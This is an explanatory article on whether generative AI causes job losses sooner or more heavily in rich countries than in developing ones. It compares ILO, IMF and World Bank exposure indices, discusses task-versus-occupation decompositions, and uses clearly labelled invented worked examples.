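# AI and job losses across countries: are advanced economies hit first?

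## What it means for job losses to reach some countries first

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or speech on request. It became widely known in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. It can now do much of the work done in offices, such as drafting letters, translating, programming and answering customers. When software takes over a task, an employer may need fewer workers, which economists call displacement. Dismissals are its most visible form, but displacement also includes leaving a post empty after someone retires or cutting a graduate intake from fifty to thirty.

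Office work makes up a larger share of employment in rich countries than in poor ones, where more people farm, build or sell goods from a stall. Many people therefore expect AI to cause job losses in the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan before it does in India or Kenya. That expectation combines three claims: that rich countries have more jobs AI could do, that their losses come earlier, and that their losses are larger. The first claim does not imply the other two, although it seems to, which is why people conflate them.

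A country can have many office jobs that AI could do and still lose few of them, because its firms are slow to buy the software or its laws make dismissal expensive. Another country might lose its translators and junior programmers within a year but hardly any other jobs after that, so its losses would come early and stay small. A country where losses begin five years later could still lose more jobs in the end.

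One country's job losses can be larger than another's as a share of employment but smaller in number. A loss of 1% of employment in a country with 34 million workers, roughly the size of the United Kingdom's workforce, is 340,000 jobs. A loss of 0.1% in a country with 600 million workers, which is nearer to India's scale, is 600,000 jobs, nearly twice as many despite being a tenth of the share. Researchers mostly compare shares, which are a better measure of the strain on a national labour market but don't show how many people are affected.

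### Which countries count as rich

Two official lists are in common use. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sorts economies into 43 "advanced economies" and 154 "emerging market and developing economies". The advanced group includes the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, the euro area, South Korea and Singapore, and has about 14% of the world's people. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the classification is "not based on strict criteria, economic or otherwise". Bulgaria joined the advanced group when it adopted the euro in January 2026.

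The World Bank groups economies only by gross national income per person. Under the thresholds in force since July 2026, a high-income country has more than $14,375 a year per person and a low-income country $1,175 or less, with two middle-income groups in between (Our World in Data, *World Bank income groups*, 2026). "Developing countries" here means all countries below the high-income threshold. The World Bank's list for the year to June 2026 had 87 high-income economies. These included all 43 of the IMF's advanced economies, as well as Poland, Hungary, Chile and Saudi Arabia, which the IMF classifies as emerging and developing. China was upper-middle-income and India lower-middle-income.

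The income groups also change every July. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) describes the latest revision, which moved the Philippines, Viet Nam, Jordan, Sri Lanka and Micronesia from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo out of the low-income group. No country entered or left the high-income group. Viet Nam moved up through years of export growth, Jordan because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo mainly because a census lowered its population estimate. So an average for "lower-middle-income countries" may include the Philippines, with its large call-centre industry, in a 2025 study but not in a 2027 one, and the average could change even if employment in every country stayed the same.

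### Why the net effect can go either way

The usual tool for thinking about machines and jobs is the task model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or capital, meaning machines and software. Automation moves some tasks from people to capital. This shift, called the displacement effect, always lowers workers' share of income.

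Two effects work against job losses from automation. One is the productivity effect. If AI makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and the extra production requires people for the tasks AI doesn't do. The other is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. New tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation may raise or lower it, even when it makes the economy more productive.

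An industry's total wage bill equals the value it produces multiplied by labour's share of that value. Suppose an insurance industry produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, and AI then cuts labour's share from 60% to 54%.

- If cheaper policies raise output by 5%, the wage bill is 0.54 × 105 = 56.7. At unchanged wages, the industry employs 5.5% fewer people.
- If output rises by 15%, the wage bill is 0.54 × 115 = 62.1, and employment grows by 3.5%.
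- If output rises by only 5% but new tasks, such as checking the software's decisions, bring labour's share back up to 58%, the wage bill is 60.9 and employment grows by 1.5%.

Without new tasks, the break-even point is a rise in output of about 11%. So the worst technology for workers is a mediocre one, just cheap enough to replace them but not cheap enough to bring in many new customers. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to the United States, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

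The effects can also be spread across countries. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with software, workers in the Philippines lose their jobs, while the savings, and any new hiring they pay for, may be in the United States.

The task model doesn't show when job losses happen. *AI and jobs*, a review of the theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that most such models compare the economy before a change with the economy after everyone has adjusted. They leave out the months of unemployment, the mismatched skills and the slow moves between occupations. This is a serious gap when the question is which countries lose jobs first, and only data can fill it.

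### From exposure to job loss

A simple chain helps to keep the pieces apart:

*gross loss (as a share of employment) = exposure × adoption × share of exposed work that firms cut*

A country's gross job loss from AI is the product of three factors. Exposure is the share of the country's work that AI could technically do. Adoption is the share of that exposed work where employers use AI. The third factor is how much of this work firms then stop paying people to do. The loss is gross because it leaves out any jobs that AI adds. Net job change is the jobs added minus the jobs cut or left unfilled.

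The numbers below are invented.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Adoption | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of exposed work that firms cut | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gross loss | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| New jobs because of AI | 0.8% | 0% |
| Net job change | −0.4% | −0.1% |

The rich country's gross loss is twelve times the poor country's. Exposure accounts for a factor of three and adoption for a factor of four, so exposure figures alone would badly understate the gap. New jobs then narrow it. The rich country adds 0.8%, which leaves it with a net loss of 0.4%, only four times the poor country's. If the new jobs came to more than 1.1%, the rich country would have the smaller net loss despite its much larger gross loss, and which country AI had hit harder would depend on which measure was used.

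Most people care about net job losses, which are the hardest figures to get. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most studies look at job loss and job transformation, while few assess job creation, and they knew of no academic work that systematically tried to predict new occupations. Much of the international evidence therefore covers gross losses or exposure alone. Exposure measures whether automation is feasible, not how likely it is or how soon it will happen.

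The chain also suggests why job losses might differ between countries with similar incomes. If the rich country's exposure and adoption stay the same but its firms cut 2% of the exposed work instead of 10%, because workers are scarce or dismissal is costly, the gross loss drops from 1.2% to 0.24%. The chain also shows that the timing of losses is separate from their size. If adoption in the poor country climbs to 0.40 some years later, its gross loss reaches 0.4%, still smaller than the rich country's because exposure limits it. If AI learns to do more manual work in the meantime, exposure would rise and so would that limit.

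The middle term, adoption, has to mean adoption in the exposed jobs, and a national average can be a poor estimate of it. In a low-income country where few people are online, the clerks and bookkeepers whose work AI could take over may well be online. If adoption in those jobs is 0.30 instead of 0.10, the poor country's gross loss triples.

### Why hiring moves before unemployment

An employer that needs fewer people can shrink cheaply by not replacing those who leave. If a firm has 1,000 staff, 100 leave in a normal year and it fills only half of the vacancies, it will be 5% smaller after a year without dismissing anyone, paying severance or attracting news coverage. The people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired. Some of them take other jobs or stay at university, so they are not counted as unemployed.

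According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, American human-resource executives see AI's impact more in merged roles and avoided hiring, in jobs where AI can automate many tasks. The institute adds that pockets of disruption may be hard to see in aggregate data, and that AI may be part of the reason unemployment among new American graduates stood at 5.6% in early 2026. Job advertisements and the hiring of early-career workers are therefore the places to look for the first signs. A country may already have lost jobs to AI even if its unemployment rate has not changed.

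Most researchers measure changes from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The release was sudden and reached much of the world at once, so the same date can be used for many countries. The usual method is an event study, which compares jobs exposed to AI with other jobs. Suppose that after the release, advertisements for exposed jobs fall by 10% and those for other jobs fall by 6%. The 6% presumably reflects the general state of the economy, and the study attributes the remaining 4 percentage points to AI.

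The date has weaknesses. In late 2022, interest rates were rising in many rich countries, and technology firms were reversing a pandemic hiring spree, which hurt programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The release date also doesn't show when people began using the tool, and the 2022 model could do far less than its successors. The method also measures only relative losses. If AI lowered or raised hiring equally in both groups of jobs, an event study would not detect the change, so a larger estimate in one country than in another does not by itself mean a larger total loss there.

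### The main positions

The view that rich countries will lose jobs to AI first rests mainly on their greater exposure. The World Bank (2026), presenting its *World Development Report 2026*, estimates that 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. AI use is also much more common in rich countries, but it is unclear whether job losses follow the same pattern.

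Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) agree in *Disruption without Dividend?* that poorer countries have fewer jobs at risk of automation. But the workers who hold those jobs typically have good enough internet connections for AI to displace them, even in low-income countries, while many of the workers whom AI could help do not. The harm may therefore arrive faster than the gains, which the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, summed up as a risk of disruption before benefits. This describes the order of events within poorer countries, so rich countries could still lose jobs first. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that even small losses in poorer countries matter because office posts make up a disproportionate share of the good jobs there, and in today's rich countries clerical work was once a broad route into decent employment, particularly for women.

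Others doubt that AI has caused enough job losses yet to rank countries by them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no unusually fast shift in the mix of US occupations since 2022. Nor were people from jobs highly exposed to AI staying unemployed for longer. A research review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the evidence on AI's current effect inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

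The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this calm is deceptive. In July, Fortune (2026) described declines of more than 4% a year in exposed occupations that show up only when the data are split by age and exposure. The two readings are closer than they sound. The invented rich country's gross loss of 1.2% over four years averages 0.3% of employment a year, before counting any new jobs. An ordinary slowdown or boom could easily hide a loss that small.

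Income alone cannot explain why job losses reach some countries first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report less hiring of junior staff at American companies that adopted AI, but negligible effects in Denmark, which is also on both lists of rich countries.

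## Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect, by country income

The argument that rich countries will lose jobs first starts from exposure. Exposure figures, such as 14.2% of jobs, are estimates rather than counts of jobs already lost. To produce them, researchers break occupations into tasks, judge which tasks AI could do, and count how many people in each country work in the occupations that score highly.

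### Building an exposure index

The ILO's 2025 index is the best one to go through step by step because the most recent country comparisons use it. The ILO built it with NASK, Poland's National Research Institute.

The team started the index with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official classification of occupations, which maps onto the international classification, ISCO-08. Gmyrek and colleagues, who used the index for their 135-country study, count this as an advantage over most other indices, which rely on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of American jobs.

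According to the ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?*, each task then gets a score from 0 (generative AI cannot do it) to 1 (generative AI can do all of it). The team combined a survey of 1,640 workers with experts' checks and AI models' predictions to produce the scores.

The next step is to calculate the average and standard deviation of the task scores for each of 436 occupations. The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores, and is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. The scores below are invented.

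| Occupation | Task scores | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Event organiser | 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Bricklayer | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The spread matters because an average doesn't show what work would be left for the worker. Software could take over the event organiser's invitations and invoices, but she would still have to inspect the hall and deal with the caterer. The data-entry clerk would have no comparable tasks left. Some evidence suggests that employers respond to this difference. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research by Hampole and co-authors, which found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased with the spread.

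From the two numbers, the ILO sorts occupations into six categories. Two of them, "not exposed" and "minimal exposure", stay out of the headline totals. The other four are called gradients:

- Gradient 1 has a low average and a wide spread. AI could do a few of the tasks, but the job as a whole still depends on a person.
- Gradient 2 has a moderate average and a wide spread.
- Gradient 3 has an above-moderate average, though some tasks remain much less exposed.
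- Gradient 4 has the highest average and a narrow spread. AI could do most of the job's current tasks.

By these descriptions the invented clerk belongs in Gradient 4, the event organiser in Gradient 2 and the bricklayer in none of them.

The calculation uses country data only at the last step, for the number of people who work in each occupation. Suppose that in a rich country 10% of workers have jobs like the clerk's, 25% have mixed jobs like the event organiser's, and 65% have jobs like the bricklayer's. In a poor country the shares are 2%, 13% and 85%. Total exposure is then 35% in the rich country and 15% in the poor one. The occupation scores are the same in both, so the whole gap comes from the mix of occupations. The method assumes that clerks in Mali and Poland do identical work, which is untrue but hard to avoid in a global index.

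### Results from the ILO scores

The ILO applied its scores to labour-force surveys from more than 140 countries. About 25% of the world's jobs fell into one of the four gradients. The share was 34% in high-income countries, 25% in upper-middle-income countries, 20% in lower-middle-income countries and 11% in low-income countries.

These totals include many jobs in which AI could do only a few of the tasks. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) places just 3.3% of the world's workers in the highest-risk category. In its press release for the index, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO says that jobs are more likely to be transformed than replaced. It also reports that in high-income countries, the jobs at highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's. Clerical work, which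 has the highest exposure, accounts for much of this gap.

Gmyrek and colleagues applied the same occupation scores to a different set of national data. They had individual survey records for 50 countries. For the rest, they had only employment by broader occupational group, so they filled in the detailed occupations using data from a similar country, matched on its mix of occupations, internet use, region, population and GDP per person. They found exposure of about 32% in high-income countries and about 15% in low-income ones. Exposure was 30% or more in the United States and France, and 10% or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

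Both estimates use the same occupation scores, so the difference between the ILO's 11% for low-income countries and this study's 15% must come from the country data and how the researchers averaged them. The difference is large. Exposure in rich countries is about three times that in the poorest on the ILO's figures, and about twice on this study's newer ones. The matching might also slightly strengthen the link between exposure and income, because it fills in detail for countries using data from others with similar GDP per person. The 135 countries have about two-thirds of the world's employment but don't include China or Japan. Without China, the sample covers only 31% of employment in upper-middle-income countries. The study's averages are therefore better evidence about Europe, the Americas and South Asia than about East Asia.

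The gradients matter more for job losses than the total share of jobs exposed to AI. Worldwide, Gmyrek and colleagues place about 17% of employment in Gradients 1 and 2, where they expect AI mostly to assist workers, and about 8% in Gradients 3 and 4, where automation is more likely. The share in Gradients 3 and 4 varies much more with country income. It includes 17% of women and about 11% of men in high-income countries, compared with less than 3% of both in low-income countries.

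The World Bank's estimates follow the same division. *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in developing ones. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing ones. A job in a rich country is therefore about three times as likely to be at risk of automation, but only slightly more likely to benefit from augmentation. The World Bank also draws on the ILO scores, so its figures don't independently support the 135-country study.

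Studies draw the line between the two kinds of exposure in different places, so the percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Gmyrek and colleagues count Gradient 3 as exposed to automation, while the ILO groups it with Gradients 1 and 2, as occupations where only some tasks lend themselves to automation. Under the narrower definition, only Gradient 4 would count. If women hold about 45% of jobs in high-income countries, the 9.6% and 3.5% above imply that about 6% of all jobs there are in Gradient 4, less than half of the World Bank's 14.2%.

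Low- and middle-income countries probably have more at-risk jobs in total than high-income countries, even though a smaller share of their jobs is at risk. They have about 6.8 billion people, between four and five times as many as high-income countries. If jobs are split in roughly the same proportion, low- and middle-income countries have about 20 at-risk jobs for every 14 in high-income countries.

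### The IMF's larger figures

The best-known estimates come from *Gen-AI*, a 2024 IMF staff note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues. They put the share of jobs that AI would affect at almost 40% worldwide, about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging market economies and 26% in low-income countries.

The exposure estimates use a method developed by Felten and co-authors, which compares the capabilities of AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, with the human abilities each occupation requires. Judges and filing clerks are both rated as highly exposed because both work with text all day.

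To distinguish jobs that AI might replace from those it might assist, the IMF team added an index of complementarity, which estimates how far an occupation is shielded from replacement. The index is based on the skill level required and the job's social, ethical and physical setting. Judges score high because few societies would let unsupervised software decide a verdict, so AI is more likely to assist them than to replace them. Clerks have less of this protection, and telemarketers are the note's main example of workers who lack it. The measure depends on attitudes as well as technology, and attitudes may differ between countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that where trained doctors are scarce, people might welcome medical consultations with AI.

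In advanced economies, 27% of employment was in highly exposed occupations with high complementarity and 33% was in highly exposed occupations with low complementarity. The second group is the closest IMF equivalent to jobs at risk of automation. The corresponding shares were 16% and 24% in emerging market economies and 8% and 18% in low-income countries. In more detailed data for individual countries, total exposure was almost 70% in the United Kingdom, almost 60% in the United States, 41% in Brazil and 26% in India.

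Income predicts exposure well for groups of countries but less well for any two countries, because the groups overlap considerably. The low-complementarity share ranged from 25.9% to 46.1% across advanced economies, and from 1.4% to 33% across low-income countries. At least one low-income country therefore had a larger share of its workers in the riskiest group than at least one advanced economy.

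The 2024 totals are now dated, but the IMF still uses the classification behind them. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) applies it to study the spread of AI skills in job advertisements. Five years after these skills appeared, employment in high-exposure, low-complementarity occupations was 3.6% lower in regions with greater demand for AI skills than in other regions. This suggests that the category identifies vulnerable jobs, but a comparison between regions doesn't establish that a country with more of these jobs loses them sooner.

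### Different totals, same order

The last column of the table below shows the share in the richest group divided by the share in the poorest group for which the source gives a figure.

| Estimate | What it counts | Richest group | Poorest group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, total | Occupations with above-median exposure | 60% | 26% | 2.3 |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, low complementarity | The less shielded part of that total | 33% | 18% | 1.8 |
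| ILO, 2025 index | Gradients 1 to 4 | 34% | 11% | 3.1 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Gradients 1 to 4 | 32% | 15% | 2.1 |
| World Bank, automation | Gradients 3 and 4 | 14.2% | 4.5% (all developing countries) | 3.2 |
| World Bank, augmentation | Gradients 1 and 2 | 18.7% | 16.2% (all developing countries) | 1.2 |

Much of the gap between the IMF's 60% and the ILO's 34% comes from their different thresholds for exposure. The IMF counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so about half of all occupations qualify regardless of what AI can do. Its 60% means that three in five workers in advanced economies are in the more exposed half of occupations. If AI became twice as capable but the ranking of occupations stayed the same, the IMF's figure would still be 60%, while the ILO's totals would rise because its categories are based on the task scores themselves.

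Other differences in method add to the gap. The IMF assessed AI in general, while the ILO assessed only generative AI. The IMF also used its own country groups, and its global comparison used 72 broad occupational groups instead of 436 detailed ones. These differences don't make one total right and the other wrong, but they mean that the drop from 60% to 34% is not evidence that the danger has fallen.

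The order of the income groups stays the same under all these choices because rich countries have more people in offices and fewer in fields. Any index that scores office work above farm work will put rich countries on top, whatever cutoff it uses. In the invented example, counting only jobs like the clerk's gives 10% against 2%, and counting the mixed jobs as well gives 35% against 15%, so the rich country's lead shrinks from five times to a little over two. The real figures show a similar pattern, with the widest gap for automation and the narrowest for augmentation. The evidence is therefore solid that rich countries have greater exposure on average, but much weaker on how much greater it is.

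### How far agreement between indices counts

The indices' occupation scores are also fairly similar. Among six widely used sets of scores, the correlations between pairs range from 0.55 to 0.91, and 13 of the 15 are above 0.7. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

These correlations are weaker evidence that the indices are accurate than they appear. The highest, 0.91, is between the ILO's 2025 index and its own 2023 version. Four of the other scores come from two research groups, Felten's and Eloundou's, and both start from O*NET's descriptions of American jobs. Eloundou and co-authors used a GPT model to rate which tasks it could help with, and the ILO teams used such models too. If O*NET describes bookkeeping badly, or if the models' ratings overstate how well they can do it, every index that relies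 on them will be wrong in the same direction and the correlation will stay high. A high correlation also doesn't show that two indices agree on how many jobs are exposed. They can rank occupations almost identically while one counts 60% of jobs as exposed and the other 34%.

Indices from before generative AI are a better test, and they give conflicting results. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, compares several indices with wages. The correlation is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2017 scores, meaning that lower-paid jobs tended to be more at risk, but +0.54 for Felten's. The experts whom Frey and Osborne consulted thought that AI would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work. Scores like theirs would give little reason to expect rich countries to be more exposed. The present ranking of countries therefore depends on a judgement about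 what AI is good at, which experts have revised drastically within a decade. The newer judgement is much better supported, since anyone can now watch AI write and program, but it could still change if robots improve.

### What the scores leave out

Every index takes today's jobs as given, but new technology often makes a task unnecessary without performing it. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work when offices replaced typewriters with computers, although nobody ever built a robot to repair typewriters. A 2015-style task score for these mechanics would have been close to zero. A score can also be too high, when a firm reorganises and a supposedly automatable task turns into a new one that needs a person.

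All scoring involves judgement. Workers know their jobs but may misjudge the technology because they fear it or don't know it well. Experts tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI models' information about work comes mostly from text. The ILO combines scores from all three, which probably cancels some of these errors but not the ones they share.

The scores also leave out prices. AI may be able to do a task but cost more than the person who does it now, which is more likely where wages are low. The scores don't measure whether people use the software or have an internet connection. The ILO therefore describes its totals as an upper threshold, the share of employment that AI could affect if everyone put it to full use. In a country with poor electricity supply, the actual effect could be far below that threshold.

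Even as an upper limit, the figure is incomplete because it covers only direct effects. Paralegals and financial analysts who lose their jobs look for work in related occupations such as compliance and auditing, where the extra competition hurts people whose own jobs AI cannot do. According to the brief, highly exposed occupations are at the centre of the network of job moves, close to many others, while manual and care work is at the edge. The IMF note likewise leaves out trade links between countries.

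### What exposure implies about timing

Confidence that rich countries will be hit first comes partly from the IMF note. Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote that advanced economies would feel both the benefits and the pitfalls of AI sooner, largely because more of their jobs consist of mental work. But their exposure figures don't estimate when jobs will be affected, and they say the pace of adoption is hard to foresee. In its brief, the ILO says governments should not use exposure measures to forecast job losses.

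Exposure estimates can indicate which countries would see job losses first, but only with an assumption about how quickly employers cut jobs. If employers everywhere cut 2% of the jobs that the World Bank counts as at risk of automation each year, high-income countries would lose about 0.28% of their jobs a year and developing countries 0.09%. Losses would begin at the same time in both groups, but high-income countries would reach a total loss of 0.5% in under two years, and developing countries in about five and a half. The decline would therefore become visible in employment statistics first in high-income countries.

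This result depends on the assumption that employers in rich and developing countries cut at-risk jobs at the same pace. Developing countries would reach the 0.5% mark first if their employers cut these jobs more than about three times as fast as those in rich countries. If they cut more slowly than employers in rich countries, as the low use of AI in poor countries might suggest, rich countries would reach the mark first by a wider margin than exposure alone implies.

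## How the mix of industries and tasks changes a country's exposure

A country can be more exposed than its neighbour because more of its people do the kinds of work AI can do, or because people with the same job title do different tasks. A bank clerk might work on email and spreadsheets in one country but stamp paper forms and carry files in another. The exposure figures for rich and developing countries reflect only the mix of jobs, because the indices behind them give each occupation the same score worldwide.

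A country's exposure can change faster through the tasks within jobs than through its mix of jobs. The mix shifts over decades, as people leave farms and their children train for office work, while tasks can change as soon as an employer buys computers.

### Splitting the gap between two countries

The numbers below are invented. Exposure is the share of each kind of work that AI could do.

| | Workers in A | Exposure in A | Workers in B | Exposure in B |
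|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 30% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.4 |
| In-person services | 50% | 0.2 | 30% | 0.2 |
| Industry and farming | 20% | 0.1 | 60% | 0.1 |
| Whole country | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.16 |

Each total is the sum of each share multiplied by its exposure. For A, that is 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.30, or 30%. The same calculation gives 16% for B, so the gap is 14 percentage points.

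The mix of work accounts for 10 points of the gap, calculated by giving each kind of work the average exposure of the two countries and letting only the shares of workers differ. Office work then has an exposure of 0.5, and the share of workers in it is 20 percentage points higher in A, which adds 10 points. In-person services add 4 points, and industry and farming together subtract 4. Differences in tasks account for the other 4 points, calculated by using the average shares of workers and letting only exposure differ. Only office work differs in exposure, so this part is its average share of workers times the difference in exposure, or 20% × 0.2.

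The results depend on the choice of weights. With A's weights instead of the average, the mix accounts for 12 points and tasks for 6, a total of 18, which is 4 more than the actual gap. The total is too high because B's office workers are less exposed than A's, but B also has fewer of them, so the lower score applies to fewer people. Economists report this overlap separately as an interaction term, here −4 points. Tasks therefore explain 29% of the gap with average weights and 43% with A's weights.

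### What the mix of jobs explains

The mix of occupations alone produces large gaps in exposure between countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) averaged the ILO's exposure scores for occupations across the workforce of each of 141 countries. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Farming accounts for 0.4%, 35% and 73%, respectively. The national scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry.

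The white-collar share of employment accounts for 91% of the variation between countries in this index, and income per person accounts for 77%. A strong relationship with the white-collar share was almost inevitable, because the index gives white-collar jobs high scores and uses the same scores in every country. But the comparison helps to explain why countries with similar incomes differ. For example, the Philippines and Viet Nam are in the same World Bank income group but score 0.252 and 0.225.

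The mix also explains why women are more exposed than men in some countries and less exposed in others. Women are more exposed in 126 of the 138 countries where Murugan and colleagues could compare them with men, mostly because more women work in offices and sales. In India and Pakistan, women are less exposed because more of them work on farms and in household businesses.

When exposure scores don't vary by country, most of the gap between low-income and high-income countries comes from how few college graduates low-income countries have. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 32.5% of graduates in low-income countries work in exposed occupations, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries. For all workers, the figures are about 15% and 32%.

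World Bank economists Demombynes, Langbein and Weber reached a similar conclusion in *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, using labour-force data from a smaller set of 25 countries with 3.5 billion people. Exposure was clearly lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, with middle-income countries in between. They attribute this partly to poorer countries having more jobs that consist of manual work or dealing with people face to face. They also found that a lack of electricity and internet access lowered exposure further, especially in low-income countries, where they expect AI's effects on jobs to be smaller and slower.

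The mix of jobs at home leaves out money earned abroad. Many families in Tajikistan live on wages sent home from Russia, so they could lose income to AI even if no jobs disappear in Tajikistan. Tajikistan's own exposure score is 0.222, well below average, while Russia's is 0.298. When Murugan and colleagues counted the wages sent home according to the country where people earned them, Tajikistan's score rose to 0.300. The same adjustment raised the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where such payments exceed 10% of GDP.

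### The same job title, different tasks

When Cazzaniga and colleagues presented their estimates in March 2024, they said that exposure differed between countries such as the United Kingdom and India largely because of their mix of broad occupational groups. The estimates gave each occupation the same score in every country, so little else could explain the difference. To test whether tasks matter too, researchers need to know what people with the same job title do in different countries.

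Two international surveys ask workers how often they read documents, use a computer, do physical work or face problems that take at least half an hour to think through. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a survey of adult skills called PIAAC, and the World Bank ran a similar one, STEP, in cities in poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues combined the answers from 46 countries. They paid particular attention to non-routine analytical tasks, meaning reading and problem-solving that follow no fixed procedure, because generative AI is well suited to helping with these.

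Workers in developing countries do substantially fewer analytical tasks, even in occupations that the index scores as highly exposed. In high-income countries, the analytical content of jobs rises as exposure increases from Gradient 1 to Gradient 3. In middle-income countries, it starts lower and rises less. Workers in poorer countries also use computers less and do more routine manual work than workers in the same occupations in richer countries.

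Gmyrek and colleagues then estimated how exposure varied with four kinds of task (computer use, routine manual, analytical and interpersonal), and used the result to predict an adjusted exposure score for each occupation in each country. National exposure followed GDP per person more closely after the adjustment. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore moved up. The researchers conclude that the standard scores overstate exposure in developing countries. But they did not sort the jobs into gradients again, so their figure of 15% for low-income countries is still unadjusted and probably too high, by an unknown amount.

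The evidence about tasks in poorer countries is also thinner than a count of 46 countries suggests. In the STEP surveys, an average of 38% of workers gave no answer to the questions about reading, and many questions allowed only yes or no where PIAAC offered a scale. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore used the questions about computer use, the only set that nearly everyone answered, to predict the other tasks. They assumed that computer use is related to reading and problem-solving in the same way everywhere. A finding that workers in these countries do fewer analytical tasks therefore largely reflects lower computer use. The earlier researchers who devised the method found that it agreed well with the raw answers. The age of the data is a bigger concern. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, notes that the STEP surveys date from the early 2010s, and office work in Ghana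 or Viet Nam has presumably changed since then.

### How much of the gap comes from tasks

*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) extends the comparison between the invented countries A and B to real ones. It uses survey answers from 53 countries to estimate each worker's exposure, with American jobs as the reference point. When only the mix of occupations was allowed to vary, the poorest countries in the sample were about 0.5 standard deviations below the United States, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of exposure among American workers. The gap grew to 0.8 when tasks could vary as well.

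In the decomposition, tasks account for 78% of the variation between countries, occupations for 31%, and the interaction term for −9%. The interaction is negative, as in the invented example, because managers, professionals and technicians in poorer countries are both less exposed than their American counterparts and fewer in number.

The 78% must depend heavily on the method and the sample. An abstract of the same research from seven months earlier, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), put the contribution of tasks at about 47%, and jobs around the world did not change that much in that time. The sample also excludes farmers. STEP interviewed only people in towns, so Lewandowski and colleagues dropped skilled farm workers from every country to keep the comparison fair. That removes the largest difference in the mix of jobs between rich and poor countries, so including farmers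 would almost certainly give the mix a larger role.

Two teams using different exposure measures found that task differences widen the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries, though the size of this effect is less certain. Task differences also affect where the most exposed workers are. High-income countries have 26% of the employment in Lewandowski and colleagues' data but 59% of the most exposed quarter of workers. If exposure scores aren't adjusted for task differences, developing countries probably have more jobs at risk of automation in total than rich countries. Adjusting the scores could reverse that, but the most exposed quarter includes workers whom AI would help as well as those it might replace.

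The adjustment may not reduce both kinds of exposure equally. Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure varied most between countries among managers, professionals and technicians. Clerks, the workers AI is most likely to replace, were the most exposed group at every income level. Their exposure varied little across most of the income range, though it was distinctly higher in the richest countries. If the adjustment mainly lowers the scores of managers and professionals, it reduces AI's potential to help workers in poor countries more than its potential to displace them. Neither team calculated this directly, but it fits their results and would leave poorer countries worse off than their low total exposure suggests.

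Tasks can also change within a decade. Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure rose in 12 of 13 high-income countries between the 2010s and the early 2020s, mainly because computer use spread at work. Shifts between occupations contributed little. If computer use spreads in the same way through offices in developing countries, exposure there could rise even if no one moves from farming to office work.

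### Judging the same tasks in 124 countries

The usual method gives each job the same exposure score in every country, so differences between countries come only from their mix of jobs. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) instead used a language model to assess the same 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 countries. The tasks come from O*NET, the database of American jobs. A task counts as exposed if existing technology could take over a meaningful part of it, at acceptable quality and cost, under that country's conditions.

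The model classified 3.3% of the tasks as exposed in South Sudan, the lowest share, and 61.6% in China, the highest. These shares don't depend on how many people do each task, so a country's mix of jobs doesn't affect them. The differences between countries come entirely from the model's assessments of local conditions. Exposure is strongly related to income, but it varies widely among countries at the same income level, especially middle-income countries.

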